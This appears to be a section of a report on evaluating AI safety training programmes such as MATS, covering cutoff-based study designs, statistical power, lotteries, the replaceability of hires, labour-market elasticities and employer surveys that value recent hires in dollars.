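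Offers don't begin at a single score, because each mentor ranks their own applicants. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 finalists into ten groups by score. Mentors picked 30% of the third-lowest group, 2% of the next group up and 28% of the one above that. Even in the top group, they picked only 38%. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the analysis's description of a strong floor below which mentors almost never choose anyone. Exceptions may explain part of the pattern, since 14 people reached the final stage because of a good result on a programming test and another 133 because a language model had matched them with particular mentors.

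Overall, the score is only a moderate guide to what mentors want. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* finds that a finalist whom a mentor picked has a higher score than one whom nobody picked 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A better comparison is between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list. Everyone in both groups was on at least one mentor's ranked list. A researcher could treat each list as a separate competition with its own cutoff, number the applicants by their distance from the last offer on that list, and then combine the lists.

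The comparison is fair only if the people who got offers weren't much better to begin with than those narrowly rejected. MATS tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from the fellows' applications (*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*). The applications explained 8% of the variance in ratings among 57 fellows in one cohort, 34% among 67 in the next, and 26% among 55 in the third. MATS concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". These percentages probably overstate how informative applications are, because any regression on so few people fits some chance patterns. The analysis of the first cohort seems to use five predictors, and five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people.

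Thomas-Walters cites similar evidence from a senior researcher who looked back at his ratings of 60 junior people in AI safety. The average rating barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two people who turned out best had initially been rated "below average".

MATS has mentors' ratings only for the people it admitted, so it can't tell how the others would have done. Mentors also see work tests and interviews, which the analysis leaves out, and may well have had good reasons for ranking one applicant above another. If so, comparing trainees with people on the waiting list will make MATS look somewhat more effective than it is.

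There may be more luck in the process than this suggests. In three cohorts, MATS found that the programming test helped predict who got in but had no relationship with how mentors later rated them. So some people apparently got in because of a skill that made no difference to their ratings, which would make it fairer to compare them with rejected applicants. However, people admitted with low scores were probably strong in other ways, which could hide a real benefit from programming skill.

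Rejected applicants can also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 applicants in the summer 2026 round, about 26% of the total, had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some people on the waiting list will therefore probably become MATS fellows before their eighteen months end, and a study has to keep track of them.

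### How large an effect a study could detect

Suppose a researcher follows the 120 or so people in a MATS cohort and the 63 on the waiting list, and finds 60% of the whole group in the field after eighteen months. Even if MATS had no effect, the two groups would differ a little by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

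A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. With a standard error of 7.6 points, that is about 21 points. So the study would work reliably only if something like 67% of the fellows and 46% of the waiting list were in the field.

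A much smaller effect, such as 10 percentage points, would still mean 12 more people in the field from each cohort of 120. Many funders would be very happy with that, but the study would detect it only about one time in four.

Most programmes are smaller than MATS. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA, a technical training programme, takes 30. The next table assumes that each programme could find as many narrowly rejected applicants as it had participants.

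| Study | People admitted | Near-miss applicants | Smallest gap it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| one LASR Labs cohort | 16 | 16 | 49 points |
| one ARENA cohort | 30 | 30 | 35 points |
| one MATS cohort | 120 | 63 | 21 points |
| five MATS cohorts | 600 | 315 | 10 points |

These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. Regression discontinuity also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score, and it commonly needs at least two or three times as many people for the same precision. For one MATS cohort, that would raise the 21 points to between 30 and 37.

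Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programmes. This would show whether such programmes work in general, but it would provide less information about each one. Scores from different programmes also aren't comparable, so the researcher would have to measure how far each applicant scored above or below their own programme's cutoff.

Even a small study can give useful evidence against a large effect. Suppose MATS fellows enter the field at a rate 8 percentage points higher than people on the waiting list, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 23 points. A funder who had assumed that a place at MATS raises a person's chance of entering the field by 40 points would have to reconsider. The result wouldn't show that MATS doesn't work, though, because an effect of 15 points also fits the data well.

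### The few best trainees

A cutoff study measures the effect on people who only just got in, but most of a programme's value may come from a few other participants. In a comment on the audit, someone who selects participants for ML4Good said that the best three in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Another commenter wondered whether one person in a cohort of 60 might account for half its impact.

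Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help, so a programme may change less for them. That seems likely, but a small change to an exceptional career can still be very valuable. If one researcher achieves as much as twenty ordinary ones, bringing them into the field three months sooner is worth five years of an ordinary researcher's time. Exceptional people also sometimes need a programme. Hobbhahn, for example, believes he needed MATS to start Apollo.

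How much this matters depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether MATS should grow from 100 fellows to 120 needs to know about people near the cutoff, whom the study would cover. Deciding whether MATS should exist at all also requires knowing about the best fellows, and for them the funder would have to rely on case studies and judgement.

The ML4Good selector also objected that the cutoff isn't always arbitrary, since a programme may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. This doesn't really weaken the method, because a fixed standard is still a cutoff, and the selector expects the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates to be about equally good.

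### Waiting for results, and choosing by lottery

Kidd's main objection is that the most valuable results of MATS, such as new organisations and senior jobs, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, which is a long wait for someone who expects rapid progress in AI. Publications are also slow. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* records at least one paper for 12 of 87 fellows about six months after their cohort, and for 26 of 42 fellows from a cohort with about two years to publish.

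A study of earlier cohorts avoids most of the wait, because their eighteen months have already passed. Like the older surveys, it might exaggerate the effect of a training place today, but it would still be much better evidence than they are.

One commenter, who compared the field with global health, wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants for one round. The applicants picked by a lottery and those not picked are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The commenter thought researchers might then have to follow people for three to five years.

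Kidd pointed out that in practice MATS's mentors choose its fellows. The mentors are unpaid volunteers who mostly want to work with the strongest applicants. If a lottery gave them weaker ones, MATS might waste the mentors' time or lose them altogether, and mentors are much harder to find than fellows. Others thought it unfair to turn away the top applicant by chance. A supporter of the lottery answered that the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise, and that a draw is fair if everyone knows about it beforehand. Applicants who lost the draw could get a certificate showing that they had been selected before it.

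Kidd's case against drawing lots is strong for a mentor's first choice but much weaker for a mentor's last place, when the mentor can barely tell two candidates apart. If 60 mentors each agreed to one such draw, the study would have 60 people in each group and could reliably detect a gap of 25 points. Detecting a smaller gap would take several rounds, but each mentor would give up little. Other programmes have managed to randomise. Malengo (2025), which helps students from Uganda to study in Germany, already has early results from a randomised trial.

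Kidd also asked what MATS would learn from this. The commenter answered that it might learn which parts of the programme need to change. For example, fellows might get more jobs than applicants who lost the lottery, but not better ones, or they might be less likely to go into capabilities work.

### When the same funder pays for both groups

Rejected applicants often train somewhere else. Suppose Ines takes the last place at MATS and Tom, who was next on the list, joins SPAR, the mentoring programme run by Kairos. Eighteen months later both are alignment researchers, so the comparison shows no effect. But Coefficient Giving has funded both organisations, and perhaps neither Ines nor Tom would be in the field without its money. The funder wanted to know how much difference training makes compared with no training, but the study compares MATS with SPAR.

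The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose any of these programmes would raise a person's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, and 40% of the people on MATS's waiting list find an equally good place elsewhere. MATS fellows will then be only 12 points more likely to enter the field than people on the waiting list. If the researcher knows about the other training, the fuzzy method can recover the full 20-point effect by dividing 12 by 0.6, the difference between the shares of the two groups that were trained.

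The people on the waiting list who trained elsewhere are probably the most determined, so leaving them out of the comparison would make MATS look more effective than it is.

The 12 points are closer to what one more place at MATS adds while the other programmes are still running, although Tom may have taken a place at SPAR that would have gone to somebody else. The 20 points are closer to what the funder can claim for all its training grants combined, so reporting only the 12 will understate its contribution. If the funder uses the 20 to justify a larger MATS, it will probably pay too much.

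### Evaluations that nobody outside has seen

Coefficient Giving may know more about this than it has published. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. He expects it has done the same for its other large grantees.

Kidd thinks Coefficient Giving's own analyses could be better than an independent one, because judging whether research is useful takes technical knowledge and Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who have it. Other commenters found this hard to accept, since a funder has an interest in believing that its grants worked. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and said he would fund one himself if it weren't for the conflict of interest.

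He is right that it takes an alignment researcher to judge whether a paper was any good, but someone without that expertise can find out whether a rejected applicant now works at a safety organisation. Until Coefficient Giving publishes its investigations, outsiders can't tell whether it looked at rejected applicants.

A programme that ran the study privately could also keep quiet about a bad result. Thomas-Walters suggests that the researchers publish their definitions and planned analysis before they see the data, and that whoever records the outcomes shouldn't know which applicants got in.

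### What the method has found in science

Research funders have used this method to study scientists' careers, and their results give some idea of what to expect. Postdoctoral fellowships are perhaps the closest parallel to alignment training, although *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* notes that few studies have examined how a postdoctoral job affects later careers.

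The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for postdoctoral training grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they estimated that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. In a companion paper on the NIH's much larger research grants, they also found about one additional publication, an increase of only 7%. They thought many of the rejected scientists had found money elsewhere, much as Tom did.

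An effect of 20% is useful, but it is far too small to credit the grant with a recipient's whole career. These applicants already had doctorates, and most would have done biomedical research anyway, so the estimate is most relevant to MATS fellows who were already committed to alignment. The effect could be much larger for someone who would otherwise have stayed at a software company.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners of a Russian award in medicine did not increase their number of papers or citations more than rejected applicants did. When the study added contests from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, a small effect appeared, but it seemed to come from young scientists who had been publishing a lot before they applied.

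*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH research grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures taken beforehand, including their earlier publications. The winners' grants were worth $1.3 million on average over five years.

Narrowly missing the grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners'.

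One explanation is that the weaker scientists gave up after being rejected, which would raise the average of those who remained. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed scientists from the winning group until the same share of each group remained, starting with those who had many papers but few highly cited ones. The near-miss group was still ahead. They concluded that giving up couldn't explain the whole difference and that the setback itself had probably made people do better work.

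These scientists were applying for $1.3 million grants to lead their own projects, which is very different from applying for a ten-week fellowship, so we can't infer much about alignment from the numbers. The study is more useful for showing why we should also count people who leave the field. Anyone who looked only at the scientists still active would have concluded that being rejected helps. A study of MATS applicants has to include those who went back to ordinary jobs, because a fellowship's main effect may be to keep such people in the field.

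Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Over the following eight years, people just above the cutoff won more than twice as much funding as people just below it, partly because those who missed out applied less often afterwards. The Research on Research Institute reports the same pattern across more than 100,000 applications, at all six funders it examined, and attributes it largely to how often people applied again (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*).

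If alignment applicants behave the same way, some of the benefit of a fellowship comes from not being discouraged, and a programme could provide part of that benefit very cheaply. Bol suggested that funders contact people who narrowly missed a grant and encourage them to apply for another. MATS could do the same with applicants on its waiting list.

The Dutch winners also had better careers. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) quotes Bol as saying that, by the start of 2018, narrow winners from the rounds of 2000 to 2008 had a 50% greater chance of being a professor. This doesn't show that the grants created many more professors, because universities have a limited number of professorships and some winners presumably got posts that would otherwise have gone to people just below the cutoff. Each of those posts adds a professor to the winners and takes one from the near-winners, so the gap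 grows by two while the total stays the same. MATS fellows and people on the MATS waiting list often apply to the same few safety teams, so a gap between them could arise in the same way.

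## Whether someone else would have done the job

When Ines joins a safety team, the team stops looking for someone to fill the post. The next part of the formula is *K*, the share of her work that nobody else would have done in her place. A funder who assumes *K* is 1 when it is actually 0.5 will claim twice as much as it should.

### The surgeon and the charity worker

The argument comes from careers advice. One of 80,000 Hours' founding ideas was about a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to have saved 100 people, but if she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) followed a surgeon through a whole career. At two life-saving operations a week from the age of 25 to 70, she saves about 4,000 people. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work a little harder until the hospital finds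 a replacement, and other surgeons save the remaining 2,000.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave the argument an academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone almost as good, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would therefore save only one extra life a week. If she took a lucrative job and gave most of her pay away, nearly all the good her donations did would be extra, because whoever took that job instead would probably have given very little.

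In the terms used here, Sophie's *K* is 0.1, so a funder who had paid for her training could claim a tenth of her work. In a rough calculation later in the paper, MacAskill assumed that half the good done in a charity job would happen anyway, so he didn't treat a tenth as typical. He called the figures in that calculation conservative. In a footnote, he added that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in Sophie's case.

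### The retreat

In 2015 Benjamin Todd retold the surgeon example in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought people do less good in a job than they appear to, but he didn't think anyone could assume it was much less. If the best candidate for a skilled job declines, the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The best candidate may also be far better than the next, and if the best candidate accepts, the next is free to do something useful elsewhere. Todd feared the simple version of the argument had put people off joining very good organisations, including his own, and he apologised for it.

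A training funder can claim the most when the job would otherwise have stayed unfilled. If Ines had turned her job down and the team would have found someone equally good within two months, her training added at most two months of research out of six years, or about 3%.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objected instead that some firms don't have a fixed number of posts to fill, so a new recruit takes nobody's place. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm that by his account hired every qualified person it could find.

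Paul Christiano replied in the comments that someone has to decide where the bar is. A firm hires people who will make it money, and how much money one more person can make for it depends on how crowded the whole sector is. As people join the sector, firms gradually raise their bars. The person who loses out may be someone who applies to a different firm two years later and would have passed the old bar.

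Kuhn also thought that labour markets were too opaque to trace these effects. Christiano agreed but saw no reason to conclude that one more applicant means one more employee. I think Christiano has the stronger argument, and it applies easily to alignment. A safety team could truthfully report that it had never turned away anyone who met its standard, even if training programmes had led it to raise that standard every year.

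### Following the runner-up

The person who loses a job to Ines usually does something else. In his thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already criticised the simple comparison for stopping at the first replacement. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes what can happen next. A software developer takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B and takes the place of a less skilled candidate, who goes to Charity C and replaces someone who wasn't really qualified.

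Suppose three equally useful safety teams have one post each. In a year, Ines would produce 10 units of useful research, Omar 9, Lucy 7 and Raj 6. Without Ines, the teams hire Omar, Lucy and Raj, who produce 22 units. If Ines also applies, she gets the job that Omar would have had.

| What happens to the others | Total research | Added by Ines | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar leaves the field; Lucy and Raj keep their jobs | 23 | 1 | 0.1 |
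| Omar gets Lucy's job, Lucy gets Raj's, and Raj leaves the field | 26 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Omar gets a job at a fourth team, which nobody else would have filled | 32 | 10 | 1 |

If Omar leaves, the case is the same as that of Sophie and her replacement. If he stays and takes Lucy's job, every team ends up with someone better than it would have had. The gains of 1, 2 and 1 add up to the difference between Ines and Raj. Omar and Lucy cancel out of the sum because they are still working, so the funder needs to compare Ines only with Raj, the person who finally left.

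If Omar is just as good as Ines and leaves the field, her training has added nothing to the field, however good her work is.

The table favours long chains by assuming that all the jobs are equally useful and that people can move between them at once. But each move takes another round of applications, and people who have just been rejected may give up, as some of the scientists who narrowly missed NIH grants did. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, warns that fellowships may be losing many promising applicants for fairly random reasons. It suggests that programmes tell strong applicants how close they came and let them go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. It doesn't estimate how many leave. A funder could probably raise *K* quite cheaply by paying for this kind of help.

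*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* advises employers to ask what candidates would do if they weren't hired. Its example is analysts at the charity evaluator GiveWell, some of whom might otherwise have gone into consulting. A safety team following this advice might hire Ines over Omar, a slightly stronger candidate, if he would continue alignment research anyway and she would otherwise work at a bank. Her *K* would then be high even though she was the weaker candidate.

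### How many jobs one more person adds

Nobody can follow every chain of replacements, but economists can estimate the average result. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains how in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). When one more person looks for work in a field, pay falls very slightly, so employers create some new jobs and some people already in the field leave for better pay elsewhere.

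How strongly each side responds is its elasticity. Let *e_d* be the demand elasticity, so that a 1% fall in pay leads employers to offer *e_d*% more jobs. Let *e_s* be the supply elasticity, so that the same fall leads *e_s*% of workers to leave. (The demand elasticity is strictly a negative number, but only its size matters here.) If *N* people work in the field and pay falls by a fraction *x*, employers create *N* × *e_d* × *x* jobs and *N* × *e_s* × *x* people leave. Together, the new jobs and the vacated ones have to make room for exactly one person:

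*N* × *e_d* × *x* + *N* × *e_s* × *x* = 1

So *x* = 1 / (*N* × (*e_d* + *e_s*)). Employment rises by the number of new jobs:

*N* × *e_d* × *x* = *e_d* / (*e_d* + *e_s*)

The size of the field cancels out. In a field of 500 people where both elasticities are 1, one new person lowers pay by 0.1%, so employers create half a job and half a person leaves. These figures are averages. For example, if 1,000 new people would lead to 500 more jobs, each adds half a job.

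The answer always lies between 0 and 1:

- **Fixed posts.** If employers won't create jobs at any level of pay, *e_d* is 0 and so is the result. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's examples are training places for doctors and barristers in Britain. Every newcomer keeps somebody else out.
- **Equal elasticities.** If employers and workers respond equally strongly, the result is one half.
- **Hiring everyone above a bar.** If employers will take any number of qualified people at the going salary, *e_d* is unlimited and the result approaches 1.

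O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guessed that a newcomer to banking adds less than half a job, because bankers can easily move to other work. His guess for charities was between half a job and one job, since people who want to work for a charity are less likely to leave over pay. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary labour markets.

Alignment is hard to place. Alignment researchers often care deeply about their work, which should keep *e_s* low, but most of them could earn more in industry, which could raise it. If a nonprofit spends a fixed sum on salaries, a 1% fall in pay lets it hire about 1% more people, so its *e_d* is 1. If pay has little effect on whether its researchers stay, with an *e_s* of 0.25, one more researcher adds 0.8 of a job. If they leave readily when pay falls, with an *e_s* of 4, one more adds 0.2.

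Economists haven't measured these elasticities well even in much larger professions. One study that O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites estimated the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. With an *e_d* of 1, those estimates imply anything from 0.2 to 0.9 of a job.

The formula also holds only if pay can fall. MATS did admit more fellows after it cut its stipend. But a safety team with an advertised salary and a long list of applicants probably won't cut the salary when one more person applies. It will hire the same number of people and turn one more away. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan makes the same point about industries where a minimum wage or a union agreement keeps pay from falling.

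### From jobs to research

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan assumed that all workers were equally good. To get *K*, we also have to allow for differences in quality. Let *p* be the fraction of a job that one more person adds, and let *r* be the quality of the person who leaves the field, relative to the trainee. Then

*K* = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*

If the number of posts is fixed and the replacement would have been 90% as good, *K* is 0.1, as it was for Sophie. If Ines adds half a job on average and the person who leaves would have been 60% as good, *K* is 0.7. The funder can then keep most of its claim, even though half of the trainees displace somebody.

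An extra researcher may also do less good than the average one, even if nobody else would have had the job. Lewis (2015), in *How many lives does a doctor save?*, pointed out that if a country had one fewer doctor, the others would take over that doctor's most important work. An extra doctor therefore does less good than the average one. Similarly, a safety team that can afford another researcher presumably assigns people to its best projects first, so the extra researcher gets a project that would otherwise have waited. A funder who values every added year at the team's average will claim somewhat too much.

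### Junior and senior posts

The best recent evidence on how safety organisations decide whom to hire comes from MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had money to grow but too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they hired very selectively and preferred candidates who could work independently from the start. Some larger organisations had capacity for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

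A limit on headcount fixes the number of posts, and a shortage of supervisors has much the same effect for beginners. If a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, a fourth good junior doesn't create a fourth place. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) is consistent with this. Of 69 jobs open at eight safety organisations in June, 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs in the field are never publicly advertised.

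Safety organisations seem to turn away some people who are good enough. When Apollo Research was new, it estimated in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that far more of its applicants met a reasonable bar than it could hire, perhaps enough to start several other organisations.

The economists' formula can't give a result above 1, but a trainee who becomes a team leader and takes on three juniors may add four researchers to the field, and Hobbhahn added an organisation. So it matters a good deal to a funder how senior its trainees eventually become. Someone who fills one of a fixed number of junior posts this year may add very little at first, but a great deal in five years if they become a supervisor whom the field would otherwise have lacked.

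Displacement can also happen before anyone applies for a job. British medical schools have a limited number of places, so a student who takes one keeps another out. A funder that pays for an extra place at MATS displaces nobody, but if it gives someone a personal grant to take an existing place, the next applicant on the list loses out. This isn't always the case, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

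### When the funder and the employer want different things

The calculation so far assumes that the funder and the employer agree on what good research is. Suppose a safety team at an AI company can't decide whether to hire Ines or Omar. She would study whether models deceive their developers, and he would make the company's chatbot better at refusing harmful requests. The company values the two projects equally, but the funder thinks hers is worth 10 units a year and his is worth 3.

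If Omar leaves the field, the company has gained nothing from having Ines instead. But the funder values her project at 10 and his at 3, so by its standards *K* is 0.7. If those values were reversed, the funder would have paid for a loss of 7 units a year.

MacAskill's argument for lucrative careers relied on this kind of difference, between Sophie's generosity and the typical banker's. Most finalists for a job at a small alignment nonprofit probably want much the same things, but finalists at a large AI company may not. People interviewed by MATS Research said these companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety methods into products. If a fellow gets one of those jobs, the runner-up may well be a capable engineer with no particular interest in safety. That engineer would complete the assigned work but might be less likely to argue for a test nobody had asked for.

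Differences in values also make long chains worth less to the funder. Omar might take an excellent job in AI policy or pandemic prevention. A funder who cares about those fields can count some of that work, but one who cares only about alignment has to treat him as having left the field.

Funders should be cautious about this argument, because it is an easy way to raise *K*. They are likely to think that the people whose training they funded have better priorities than the other candidates. The argument would be more convincing if the employer told the funder what the runner-up would have worked on.

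### What employers know

In 2015, Todd advised job applicants to ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A funder could ask the same question each time one of its trainees gets a job. The employer knows who else reached the final round, whether it would have made one of them an offer, and how long it had been looking.

There is very little public evidence on whether someone else would have done the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers everything its author could find from about three years and still reports many gaps, with some questions answered only by old or unreliable sources. There have been many surveys. For one of them, *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety which qualities were hardest to find in applicants and how people could prepare for a job. The leaders most often recommended BlueDot's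 courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS. An employer who recommends MATS presumably thinks well of its fellows, but may have had other good candidates for the jobs those fellows took.

Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI evaluation and alignment work, tracked 500 jobs from the day they appeared on companies' own websites to the day they disappeared. The median listing stayed up for 46 days, or 41 days for alignment and interpretability jobs. A quarter stayed up for more than 110 days. Hannay hopes to make money from employers, but publishes the data and method.

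The true median is probably longer than 41 days, because the sample leaves out jobs that are still open, which are the hardest to fill. Taken at face value, 41 days is too short to suggest that most employers are struggling to find anyone. Some jobs may also have disappeared because the employer withdrew them, not because anyone was hired. And we can't tell from a long search whether the employer ended up with one acceptable candidate or five.

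Repeated advertisements are a better sign that a job is hard to fill. In the comments on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a 2025 discussion of hiring in the effective altruism movement, someone from a job board for animal advocacy reported on 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had to advertise 18% of the high-impact jobs again, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Some difference is unsurprising, because the job board counted a job as high-impact partly if the skills it required were scarce. Nobody seems to have published the rate for AI safety organisations, but if it were close to 18%, about four fifths of their searches would succeed the first time.

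Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that employers can tell who their best candidate is. On the SAT, the American university entrance test, the scores of two equally able students typically differ by 40 to 45 points by chance, on a scale from 200 to 800, despite the test's many questions and decades of refinement. A hiring process has fewer tasks, and people mark them subjectively. If an employer ran it five times and got three or four different winners, the winner of any one round would probably not be much better than the runner-up. This argument implies an *r* closer to 1 and a lower *K*. It conflicts with Todd's view that the best candidate is often far ahead, and with some employers' claims that their first choice is worth a great deal more money to them than their second.

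### Fifteen placements by headhunters

80,000 Hours has come closest to publishing the evidence a funder needs. Its headhunters send hiring managers lists of people who might suit a job in AI safety or governance. In a review of its work up to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 15 cases that year in which an organisation hired someone whom it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route.

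This is a much stricter test than counting everyone who got a job, and it shows that the headhunters changed who was hired. But 80,000 Hours also describes these as jobs that probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. That doesn't follow, because an employer can be glad to discover a new candidate and still have a good runner-up. 80,000 Hours does acknowledge that it is hard to establish what would have happened.

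The 15 are also a small part of a large effort. From 2023 to mid-2025 the headhunters ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about 5%. There may be others they never heard about. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, 2026) reports that they helped to place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. It adds that roughly half the people whom employers eventually hired for these jobs had never been in the headhunters' database of more than 16,000 candidates. So employers who had asked for help often found somebody by other means.

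The 80,000 Hours job board gives a similar impression. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports a survey in which 45 employers gave usable answers about where their top candidates had come from. About 21% of those candidates had come through the job board. The board also covers fields other than AI safety, and a top candidate isn't necessarily one the employer would have hired. Still, it seems unlikely that most of these jobs would have stayed empty without the board.

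### Asking about the finalists

Employers could answer much of this question if they kept track of their finalists. *More sharing of top candidates*, a 2025 memo, urges organisations to pass on the names of people who reached the final round but didn't get the job. The purpose is to help those people find work, but funders could use the same records to see whom their trainees had displaced.

Suppose a funder asks the employers of 20 trainees what they would have done without them. In 5 cases, the employer would have left the post empty. In the other 15, it would have hired a finalist who was 80% as good. A year later, 6 of those finalists have left the field and 9 have found other jobs in it.

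The 5 trainees whose posts would have stayed empty count in full, and the 6 whose runners-up left count for 0.2 each. How much the other 9 count depends on the jobs their runners-up took. If those jobs would otherwise have been empty, these trainees also count in full, and the average *K* is 0.76. If the runners-up displaced equally good people who then left, these trainees count for only 0.2 each, and the average is 0.4. To narrow the range, the funder would have to find the new employers of these 9 runners-up and ask them the same questions.

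## What organisations say one more hire is worth

To estimate *K*, a funder has to know how good the runner-up would have been compared with its trainee. Employers have met both, so they are probably the best people to ask. Since 2016, 80,000 Hours and the research organisation Rethink Priorities have asked organisations' leaders to answer in dollars. They usually ask how much money would leave a leader equally happy with or without a particular person.

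Suppose Ines's employer would want $300,000 to make up for leaving her post empty, and $100,000 to make up for hiring Omar instead. Omar would then be worth $200,000 to the team, or two thirds as much as Ines.

Small changes in the wording of the question can make a large difference to the answer. A leader may be thinking of an employee who has already proved their worth, or of an applicant who could turn out badly. If the question is about losing someone, leaders may differ on whether the post would stay empty for three years or be filled by the spring. The money could go to the leader's own organisation or to a whole field. Unless they are told, leaders also have to decide whether to subtract the salary they would save.

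Most of the respondents ran organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of these organisations work on AI, but others evaluate charities or campaign for animals. Nobody seems to have published dollar figures from AI safety employers alone.

### Doing without a recent hire for three years

80,000 Hours first asked organisations in August 2016 what donation they would have accepted in place of the last person they hired. The 12 answers had a mean of $505,000 and a median of $307,000. 80,000 Hours forgot to specify whether it meant a single donation or one every year. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) therefore gave the median as a range of $77,000 to $307,000, assuming that people stay in a job for about four years.

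The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), was larger and had a clearer question. Thirty-eight people filled in at least part of the form. They said how much compensation they would have needed if a typical recent hire had been unavailable to them, or to anyone else, for a further three years.

A year later, 80,000 Hours changed the question and asked respondents to imagine that the recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives the results for both years. The 2018 survey had 37 respondents, about two thirds of the people 80,000 Hours approached, and between 23 and 27 of them answered each question.

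| | Junior hire, 2017 | Junior hire, 2018 | Senior hire, 2017 | Senior hire, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Median | $250,000 | $450,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 90th percentile | $1 million | $3.21 million | $19 million | $20 million |

The junior hires included research assistants and web developers, and the senior ones were directors and chief executives. 80,000 Hours concluded that organisations would usually give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right junior person three years earlier, and over a million for the right senior one.

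The means depend heavily on a few people. In its original report on the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours gave a slightly different mean for senior hires, $7.6 million, which fell to $3.6 million without one of the 24 answers. That answer must have been roughly $100 million.

The 2017 wording is more useful to a training funder because it is about a hire arriving three years later, and a speed-up prevents that kind of delay. The median for a junior hire comes to about $83,000 for each year gained. The 2018 wording is about losing someone the organisation has already trained, which should cost more. The senior median did triple, but there were too few respondents to tell whether the wording was responsible. Some respondents had also read the 2017 results, which may have influenced their answers.

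In the 2018 survey, leaders also said how long they would be willing to wait to get two people as good as their last hire instead of one. The median was two years. If two people in two years are worth one person today, the value of a hire falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, for each year of delay. So a funder who brings someone in a year sooner adds about 29% of that person's value (1 − 1/1.41), which is much more than one year's share of a long career.

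The question confused people. A few told 80,000 Hours that the second person was worth little to them because they had no use for two employees who could do the same things. Their answers would make them look more impatient than they were. Three respondents said they would wait only six months to get two hires instead of one, which implies that a hire loses three quarters of their value with each year of delay. 80,000 Hours strongly advised readers not to base career plans on these answers.

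### Why the figures are so high

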